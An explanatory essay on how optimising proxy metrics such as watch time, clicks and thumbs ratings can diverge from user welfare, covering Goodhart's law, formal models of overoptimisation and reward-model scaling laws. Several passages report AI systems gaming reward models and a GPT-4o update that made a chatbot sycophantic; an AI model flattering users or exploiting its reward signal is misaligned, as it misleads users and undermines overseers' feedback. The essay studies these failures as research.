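# Harms from optimising proxy metrics that diverge from user welfare

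## What is a proxy metric, and why do companies optimise one?

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a company optimises in place of the thing that matters. For example, a video service may want satisfied viewers. It can't measure satisfaction directly, but it can count the minutes each person watches. So its engineers write software that predicts how long a viewer would spend on each video and puts the videos with the highest predictions at the top of the page. YouTube adopted this kind of ranking in 2012. In a post that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube reasoned that people who watch more are happier with what they have found, and added that longer viewing brings creators a more engaged audience and more revenue.

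Inferring that people are happy from the minutes they spend watching is reasonable and probably correct most of the time. But somebody can watch for three hours and wish afterwards that they had gone to bed. A company is likely to harm users when it tries hard to increase minutes watched in cases where watching more doesn't leave them more satisfied.

User welfare means how well off a product leaves its users, on whichever account of well-being one adopts, and satisfaction is only one candidate for it. Engagement is recorded use of a product, such as clicks, comments, time spent and return visits. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, defines engagement a little more narrowly, as ordinary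 user behaviour that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. This definition makes engagement a proxy for that value.

### The optimisation loop

Companies raise a metric by repeating a cycle of steps that is much the same for a news site, a social feed and a chatbot.

Companies start by logging what people click, play, share, buy or comment on, and how long they stay. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that the company's recommender learns from over 80 billion pieces of such information every day. Engineers then fit a model to the log to estimate what a given user would do with a given item. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes two models in sequence, one that picks candidate videos and one that ranks them. According to a 2016 blog digest of the paper, also titled *Deep neural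 networks for YouTube recommendations*, the ranking model predicts expected watch time and is trained on past occasions when a video was shown to a viewer, who either clicked or did not.

Stray and colleagues set out the usual arithmetic of ranking. A quick filter cuts a stock of perhaps billions of items down to a few hundred or a few thousand. Each remaining item gets a score, typically a weighted sum of predicted reactions plus other signals, such as the credibility of the source:

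score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment) + … + other signals

Here P is the predicted probability of each reaction and w is the weight that the company gives it. The weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a post about a friend's new baby has a 10% chance of drawing a like from a user and a 1% chance of drawing a comment, while a post about a local political argument has chances of 4% and 5%. If likes and comments count equally, the baby post scores higher, by 0.11 to 0.09. If a comment counts for five likes, the political post scores higher, by 0.29 to 0.15. The choice of weight reverses the order, even though nobody at the company has decided that the political post is better for people.

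A chatbot has no list to rank, so its developers use the ratings in training instead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, rates the model's responses, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores that an AI system is trained to raise. OpenAI combines several, including signals for whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the chatbot much as the weights in a feed shape the feed.

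The company then tests the change, often in an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares a metric between them. YouTube's engineers judged their recommender by watch time in such tests, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017). OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers side by side, and usage patterns. Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, spoke of "hundreds of experiments" under way at any time in a September 2026 interview reported by the trade publication PPC Land.

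If the metric rises, the company ships the new version to everyone. Many teams also set guardrails, which are limits on how far other metrics may fall. When results conflict, staff negotiate over whether a gain on one metric justifies a loss on another. People's use of the new version then generates new logs, and the process repeats.

The model learns to predict the proxy, and managers also use the proxy to decide whether to keep or discard each version. A company that removed engagement from its ranking formula but kept releasing whatever raised engagement in tests would still be optimising engagement, though more slowly.

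### Why welfare stays outside the loop

None of these steps requires anyone to find out whether users end up better off, partly because effects on welfare take time to appear. Stray and colleagues report that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender, and that most recommenders in use predict only the immediate reaction to the next batch of items. A two-week test long enough to detect a rise in clicks is probably too short to detect worsening sleep or whether someone has learned a language.

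Surveying users is also much more expensive than tracking their behaviour. Companies typically survey a very small fraction of their users, while behaviour supplies many orders of magnitude more data. Answers change with the wording of the question, and respondents tend to give answers that others would approve of. YouTube trains a model on the survey answers it receives to predict how everyone else would have answered, and keeps some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions. This is an improvement on clicks, but the predictions are still a proxy, and Stray and colleagues advise continually checking whether they drift from what people say.

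Companies that survey users must also decide what to ask about. Well-being has many parts, including health, friendships and a sense of purpose. It can look different over an evening than over a decade, and philosophers disagree about what it consists in. Asking about satisfaction doesn't fully solve the problem. Goodrow grants that a viewer may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube does not want to recommend them. A team that optimises clicks does not have to settle such questions, at least not openly.

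### From star ratings to thumbs

Early recommender systems asked people to rate items, according to a text by the non-profit Partnership on AI that Preamble has republished. In the mid-1990s, GroupLens, a filter for the discussion forum Usenet, had readers rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix later had customers give films stars. But it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to data that users produce without extra effort, such as clicks and purchases. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on each reader's click history.

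Clicks solved the shortage of data, but people click on something before they have seen it, so a click doesn't show whether they liked it. In Goodrow's example, a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights opens one promising thumbnail after another and each time finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. A ranking based on clicks counts each of those videos as a success. In a 2012 post, YouTube conceded that its ranking had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, and mentioned cleavage thumbnails. The company switched its suggested videos to watch time in March 2012 and announced the same change for search in October, with the result "less clicking, more watching". Goodrow writes that views immediately fell by 20%, and the company accepted the loss.

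Watch time can help distinguish highlights from bedroom commentary, but it doesn't measure whether viewers spent their evening well or regret it. Goodrow admits he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". By 2021 it was counting "valued watchtime", the time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars out of five. YouTube had returned to using star ratings, but it now collected them from a sample of viewers and used a model to predict the rest.

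Companies addressed a related weakness, reliance on any single signal, by optimising weighted sums of reactions. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) observes that an explicit like is better evidence than a click that someone values an item, which is a reason to give likes more weight. But one reaction can have several causes. The paper points out that people reply out of anger and watch addictive videos out of temptation. Beaupré said that YouTube now varies its weights between people and from one moment to the next, and that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value".

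Time spent is an especially poor guide to how well a chatbot serves its users, since a long conversation may mean that the user got good help or got none. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are an easy way to ask users whether a response was good, and the term "usage patterns" is broad enough to include how often people return. OpenAI finds the thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It has also found that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

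Much of this history comes from YouTube and OpenAI, which have an interest in presenting each change they made as a fix. YouTube's posts report how views and watch time moved after each change, but include no measurement of whether viewers were better off.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and psychologists had noticed the underlying problem well before video recommendation systems existed. Charles Goodhart, who was chief adviser to the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains the idea with wedding rings. The number of rings that couples buy in April predicts the number of weddings in June and, less exactly, the number of births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to reduce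 births, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation would break down. The correlation was real, but it depended on how people behaved under the old policy, and the new policy gave them reason to behave differently.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law came later. McIntyre (2000) traces it through Keith Hoskin's 1996 essay on accountability, which discussed the law, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities contains the sentence "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's version is more general than Goodhart's, and more absolute because it drops his "tend to". A measure can remain informative for quite some time after it becomes a target. How long depends on why it diverges from what it is meant to track, and Stray and colleagues note that a variety of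 causal structures can produce this divergence.

Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, reached a similar view in the same decade. He wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a schools project in Texarkana, where contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught the pupils the answers to specific questions.

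Goodhart describes a number that stops being informative, while Campbell's last clause also describes damage to the schooling. Both can happen to a video service, where watch time may become a worse sign of satisfaction and creators may change their videos to suit the ranking. In its 2012 post, YouTube was already warning creators who had shortened or lengthened their videos for this reason.

### Bad incentives and bad measurement

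Two companies could optimise the same harmful proxy for different reasons. One might maximise viewing time for profit, and would continue even if it knew that the viewing did people no good. Another might care about its viewers' welfare but mistake viewing time for a measure of it. If both were given a perfect measure of user welfare for free, the second company would change its product, while the first would ignore the measure unless improving welfare also raised profits.

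Companies optimise proxy metrics both to serve users and to make money, and their statements seldom reveal how much each motive matters. YouTube's 2012 post gives both happier viewers and more revenue as reasons, but it doesn't show what the company would have done if the two had conflicted.

There is decent evidence that bad measurement can lead organisations to optimise a proxy even without a profit motive. The Partnership on AI notes that engagement dominates recommendations even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC, whether the money comes from advertisements, subscriptions or philanthropy, because no one uses a system that produces no engagement. OpenAI also blamed measurement for the GPT-4o update, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement that the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces. That may well be true, but it is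 also a more flattering explanation than a commercial motive.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep engagement as a proxy, even if they know its flaws. Tom Cunningham's *Ranking by engagement* (2023) finds that engagement goes together with retention (users coming back), even though highly engaging content is often of below-average quality. He cites a BuzzFeed report that half of Facebook's most-seen posts about the US election in the summer of 2016 were misinformation. Beaupré said a redesign of YouTube's desktop homepage would not have shipped if it had reduced viewership.

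Engagement is an imperfect proxy for profit, even for a company with no concern for its users. Subscription services, for example, need people to stay for months, and Stray and colleagues write that current recommenders struggle with outcomes that far off. Engagement and quality sometimes rise together. YouTube reported that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid videos. Stray and Hadfield (2023) say in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* that some platform staff agree with critics that platforms should aim at long-term value to users, and that Meta has worked for some time on putting more direct user feedback into its recommenders.

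The two causes call for different remedies. Better surveys would help a company that measures badly, but would do little to change one that is content with what it already measures. Changing the law or what earns money would have more effect on the second kind of company. In practice the causes also reinforce each other, since a company that earns money from the time users spend has little reason to pay for research that might support reducing that time.

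## Why does optimising an imperfect proxy help at first and then do harm?

Companies usually adopt proxies that are related to user welfare. Many changes that raise watch time, such as better search results, are also good for viewers, so optimising the proxy helps for a while. Overoptimisation means optimising the proxy beyond the point where the true objective, in this case user welfare, starts to fall.

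A metric can also fail more mildly, by losing its connection with welfare, so that raising it further wastes engineers' time but neither helps nor harms users. Much of the theory in this area is about what turns the mild failure into the harmful one.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In its model, a decision-maker can't observe the goal, so they keep only the options that score above a threshold on a metric.

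Regressional Goodhart means selecting for noise along with the goal. Suppose a video's watch time depends partly on how good it is and partly on luck, such as how many viewers fell asleep with autoplay on. The videos with the longest watch times will tend to be both better and luckier than average, so they will be less good than their watch times suggest. Every inexact metric has this problem, but it is mild. If quality and luck are independent, vary equally and follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a video ten points above average in watch time will be, on average, five points above average in quality, and one 20 points above average in watch time will be ten points above in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general version, in which the discount depends on how much the noise varies compared with the goal. In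 these cases a higher score still means a better video on average, so regressional Goodhart leads to disappointment but not to harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount for a high score.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a product outside the range in which anyone has observed how the proxy relates to user welfare. Among people who watch between ten minutes and an hour a day, those who watch longer may well be more satisfied. If a recommender gets them to watch for five hours, the data no longer covers them, and their satisfaction may fall with every extra hour. Sometimes the company fitted a straight line to what was always a curve. In other cases the relationship itself changes past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds above those it was designed for. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal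 Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

Causal Goodhart arises when a company acts on something that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. People who enjoy a language app tend to open it every day. A nightly reminder will get more people to open the app, but they won't enjoy it more, so daily opens will become a worse sign of enjoyment. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' marks, which doesn't affect what the pupils have learned. They also point out that this can happen even to someone who understood the original relationship. Wind speed is a good guide to where to put windmills, but building many windmills in one place changes the wind.

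Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. A marketplace that ranks sellers by their star ratings gives them a reason to buy fake reviews, and video makers have a similar reason to adapt their videos to the system that ranks them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect when the decision-maker created the incentive. The name comes from a story, which they treat as doubtful, that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

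The four often occur together. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force, because Goodhart was describing a relationship that collapses when a government uses it for control, whereas the noise in a metric is there before anyone optimises it. Still, noise can do more damage than the watch-time example suggests if it isn't normally distributed.

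### When errors are usually small but occasionally enormous

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a very simple model:

metric = goal + error

For most of the paper, they assume that the error is independent of the goal. They then keep only the items that score highest on the metric, gradually raise the cutoff, and work out how the goal and its correlation with the metric change among the remaining items.

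The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how often values far from the average occur. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average adult, while wealth has a heavy tail, since a few people have many thousands of times the average. A power law is a standard model of a heavy tail. Its probability density at a value x shrinks in proportion to 1/x^β for some fixed β. The exponential distribution has a heavier tail than the normal distribution and a lighter one than a power law.

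| Goal | Error | Effect of selecting harder on the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation fades very slowly and the goal keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back to its average before any selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The metric becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal |
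| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | The correlation turns negative among the top scores |

A small example with invented numbers shows where the negative correlation comes from. Suppose a service shows only items that score above 10, and the goal lies between 0 and 1. An item with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to be shown, while an item with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Under a power law, the higher the minimum error, the further errors exceed it on average. If β is 4, errors of at least x average 1.5x, so the items shown with a goal of 0 have an average score of 15, and those with a goal of 1 have an average score of 14.5. The worse items therefore score higher on average. With exponential errors, the average excess is the same for any minimum, so the two groups have the same average score. With normal errors, the excess shrinks as the minimum rises,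 so the better items score higher on average.

At a very high threshold, the power-law errors almost entirely determine which items are selected. An item with a goal value of 1 is barely more likely to be selected than one with a value of 0, so the items shown are about as good as a random pick. Users lose everything they had gained from selection, but in this version of the model they end up no worse off than with a random pick.

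The overall correlation between a metric and a goal is a poor guide to which row of the table applies. With a bounded goal and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can become counterproductive once one keeps less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the items, where ρ is the correlation across all items. That threshold is the top 49% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, their rough threshold for a correlation of 0.99 is about one item in 50 billion (our arithmetic). Recommender systems that choose a few dozen posts from billions select far more narrowly than the top 1%, so the kind of error matters a lot. Power-law errors don't always make the threshold so strict. In an example where the goal also followed a power law, selection became counterproductive only at around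 the top one in four million.

The harm can be much greater if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but has a heavier tail when the goal is lower. Optimising the metric then lowers the expected value of the goal without limit. A feed might be a little like this if most harmful posts attracted ordinary engagement but a few attracted far more than any useful post.

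Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine in more detail what happens when the error depends on the goal. If both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the metric keeps raising the goal, however the two are correlated. They call this case benign because optimising the metric still works, even though the metric stops being informative among the top scores. If the error is instead heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small, the goal falls towards zero, its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. So the rule that heavier tails are worse holds when errors are independent of the goal, but it can fail when they aren't. It then matters more whether the items with the largest errors are also the bad ones than how heavy the tail is.

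El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a toy recommender whose suggestions gradually shift the user's taste, using a metric that underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the best metric scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, which seems right given how simple it is. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy tails are in practice. Without it, we can't tell which row of the table describes a given product.

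### When a proxy leaves out part of what people value

Random error is a crude picture of how watch time differs from welfare, because the metric often tracks some of what people value and ignores the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this situation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a designer cares about L attributes of the world, and utility rises with each of them. The attributes share limited resources, so once the system is using everything available, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a proxy that rises with some of the attributes but omits at least one, and the system keeps improving the proxy for as long as the resource limit allows.

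Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. User attention and interface space are finite, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise A + B.

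Suppose the service starts with a chronological feed at (1, 1, 7, 7), so diversity and well-being are high. No attribute can fall below zero. As the system raises A and B together, C and D fall together to make room. We calculated the numbers below ourselves; they are not from the paper. The last column leaves out advertising revenue because it benefits the company, not its users.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy (A + B) | Utility (A + B + C + D) | Utility without revenue (B + C + D) |
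|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 | 15 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 | 9 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 7.1 |

Utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, while the proxy rises throughout. This happens because each further gain in one attribute takes more away from another. At the start, an extra point of revenue takes away about a seventh of a point of diversity, which is a good trade. At (5, 5, 5, 5) it takes away a whole point, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) about seven. The final step in the table adds 0.14 to the proxy and reduces utility by nearly two points. If revenue is excluded, the total ends at less than half its starting value, so a company that counts its own income as part of the goal will underestimate the harm to its users.

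Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about such systems. The first is that if the optimisation settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits must be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use what this frees up to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so it wouldn't have settled yet. In the example, diversity and well-being both end at zero.

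The second theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. For any level of utility, however low, optimising a proxy that omits something will eventually push utility below that level, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. This condition holds, for example, when each attribute brings less and less utility for the resources it uses, with the return shrinking towards zero, and a few technical conditions are met.

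Loss can therefore be unbounded only if some attributes have no floor. In the worked example, the floors are at zero and utility can't end up below 10, even if the designers optimise a single attribute. (The example also needs these floors to fit the theory, because squaring makes an attribute of −3 use as much of the limit as one of 3.) Many features of real products have floors too. For example, a feed can't be less varied than the same post repeated forever. The theorem is more worrying for things that can fall a long way, such as a user's health.

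The paper also describes a case in which every gain on the proxy is a gain in true utility. This happens if the system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged and the proxy is the true utility calculated with those attributes at their present values. Building a system that can avoid affecting things the designer never listed is itself a difficult problem. Guardrail metrics partly apply the same idea, but they protect only what a company has thought to measure.

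Designers can also revise the proxy as they go. In the worst case this doesn't help, since a system could drastically reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the designer's best choice would be to switch it off immediately. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system is efficient, meaning it reduces omitted attributes only to improve the ones in the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of the limit used up. If the proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes, any gain on it raises utility, as long as the world stays close to where it was when the designer chose the proxy. In the example, A and B are the most sensitive attributes at (1, 1, 7, 7), so A + B was the right proxy at first. Past (5, 5, 5, 5), C and D are the most sensitive, so the designers should have switched to them.

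Combining the two approaches gives the best result. If the designer repeatedly picks the most and least sensitive attributes, lets the system trade one against the other and holds everything else fixed, the process converges to the best possible state. This result rests on three assumptions: attributes bring constant or diminishing returns, the designer revises the proxy quickly compared with how fast the system changes the world, and the designer knows how much utility a little more of each attribute would bring. The third is demanding, because a company that knew this about its users would have little need for a proxy. YouTube's successive changes of metric look like revisions of this kind, though the company hasn't shown that it made them in time.

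### Running into the boundary

In the recommender example, utility falls because the exchange rate between attributes gradually gets worse. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that the same rise and fall can happen when every exchange rate is constant until the system reaches a boundary. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to raise a reward. The system's policy is its rule for what to do in each situation.

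One can describe a policy by listing how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the points for all achievable policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the more reward it gets. The angle between the directions of the true reward and the proxy measures how wrong the proxy is.

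Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between that direction and the true reward's is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the path hits a face, it slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each new face turns the path further from its original direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation goes on.

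Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small artificial worlds, including grids, random networks of up to 512 situations and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to produce proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real products. But it shows that optimising a wrong proxy often causes no drop, particularly when the proxy is close to the true reward.

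The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimising. If the true reward is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy, the rule is to stop when the proxy gained per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. If θ is 30°, this means stopping when gains have slowed to half that rate. The path has then turned 60° away from the proxy, and the true reward could lie 30° from the proxy on the other side, at a right angle to the path. If the path turned any further, the system might be losing true reward.

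This rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss occurs because the rule stops optimisation as soon as the score on any reward function within the angle would start to fall, even if the scores on most of them would still be rising. If someone underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees protection, and the outcome can be as bad as with no rule at all. A company that wanted to use such a rule would have to estimate how far its metric is from user welfare, which would require at least some direct measurements of welfare.

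### Overoptimisation in language models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which are now several generations old, but researchers still build on the curves they found. Developers commonly train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. This training optimises a proxy for people's preferences.

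Collecting enough human judgements to trace the whole curve would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of humans. They called its scores the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results against the gold reward.

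They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from where it started, using a standard quantity called KL divergence, and took its square root, d. The gold reward R followed these formulas closely:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

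reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they reverse. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then found that it held up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it doesn't merely fit the data they used to choose it.

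Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but they didn't overoptimise more, and their gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

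Gao, Schulman and Hilton connect their results to Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms. The gap between proxy and gold reward is partly regressional, which is reflected in α. They attribute the later fall in gold reward mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, and the optimised model keeps lengthening its answers after this has stopped helping. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they cautioned that the formulas might break down for models that could.

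Later work found similar curves in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge answers and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted their results. Correcting for length did not cure the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) review this work in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and report that other groups have had some success with combining several reward models or using deliberately pessimistic scores.

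Aouad and colleagues worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Their experiments fit this well and clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to the data, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fits almost as well. Either way, adding data helps slowly, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the theoretical ceiling by only about 40% (our arithmetic, assuming every comparison is relevant to every prompt).

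Gao's and Aouad's experiments both use a model in place of the people whose preferences count, so they measure what goes wrong when a reward model copies somebody's judgement imperfectly. They don't measure the gap between what people approve of and what is good for them. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. For a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings, that gap may well be larger than the one between the reward model and the judgement it copies.

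### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

A company can safely optimise a proxy without limit if the proxy ranks every available option in the same order as user welfare does. In the geometric picture, this is an angle of zero. The condition has little practical use, because a company with such a ranking would already have solved the problem of measuring welfare. There may be no weaker condition that rules out harm completely. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that, outside trivial cases, a proxy can be exploited at the expense of the true reward unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

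Less demanding conditions restrict the kind of error or the amount of optimisation. If errors are thin-tailed and independent of welfare, selecting harder on the metric is at worst inefficient. The same is true if errors are heavy-tailed but welfare has a heavier tail. To check this, a company would have to measure welfare among its highest-scoring items, because the metric can correlate well with welfare across all items but poorly among those at the top. If the proxy omits things that users value, optimising it is safe as long as those things stay as they are, or the company revises the proxy before further optimisation would do users more harm than good.

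A company optimising an imperfect proxy may need to stop early, and to do that well it needs some idea of how wrong the proxy might be. Limiting how far a system moves from its starting point is a common way of stopping early, but it isn't always enough. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe an earlier result that, if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, there is always a policy close to the starting one that earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a low true reward.

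The usual optimisation loop has no such stopping point. A test that compares each version with the previous one on the proxy alone will show an improvement both before and after user welfare peaks.

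## How can small, tested improvements lead to a product that serves users badly?

Suppose a company changes its app only when an A/B test shows that people use the new version more. After a few hundred such changes, people may spend far more time on the app and get far less out of it, even if everyone at the company wants them to enjoy it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can happen, using a model of a platform that cares only about its users but can observe only what they do. The platform relies on revealed preference, the assumption that people want whatever they choose.

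They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will move it out of reach. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

### Two selves and four quantities

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as what the user actually wants. The user goes through a sequence of items, such as posts or videos. Four quantities describe what happens:

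- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the user is still really interested.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.

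A session starts with a stretch of real interest, in which each item brings the user a net gain of v − W. The chance that interest ends after any given item is 1 − q, so this stretch lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the reflective self would like to leave, but it only gets the chance when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. The user watches at least one extra item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) extra items on average. Each of them brings no value and costs the user W. In total:

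expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. It has a good idea of how sessions usually go, so the user stays away if a session's expected utility is negative.

Take W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, and let the platform make its content more and more moreish:

| p | Expected session length | Expected utility |
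|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Sessions double in length while utility falls to zero. If p rises further, the user stops visiting and session length drops from 10 to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only p, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with exactly zero utility. They compare the sudden drop to people announcing that they are deleting their accounts. These people are often among the heaviest users. If a company raised p in small steps, sessions would get longer in every test until the one that drove the user away.

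In reality the drop would be less sudden, because people have different things to do with their time and would quit at different points. The assumption that users can predict how a session will go may also be too optimistic. Someone who always expects to watch two videos but watches twenty could keep coming back long after their utility had become negative.

### Why session data can't separate interest from compulsion

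Average session length rises from 5 to 6 when p goes from 0 to 0.5, and utility falls from 5 to 4. Average session length also rises from 5 to 6 when p stays at 0 and q goes from 0.8 to about 0.83, but then utility rises from 5 to 6. An A/B test that compares session lengths gives the same result in both cases.

Looking at the full distribution of session lengths doesn't help either, because swapping p and q leaves it unchanged. For example, content with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 produces the same distribution as content with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, but if v is 4, a session is worth 14 to the user with the first and only 2 with the second (our arithmetic).

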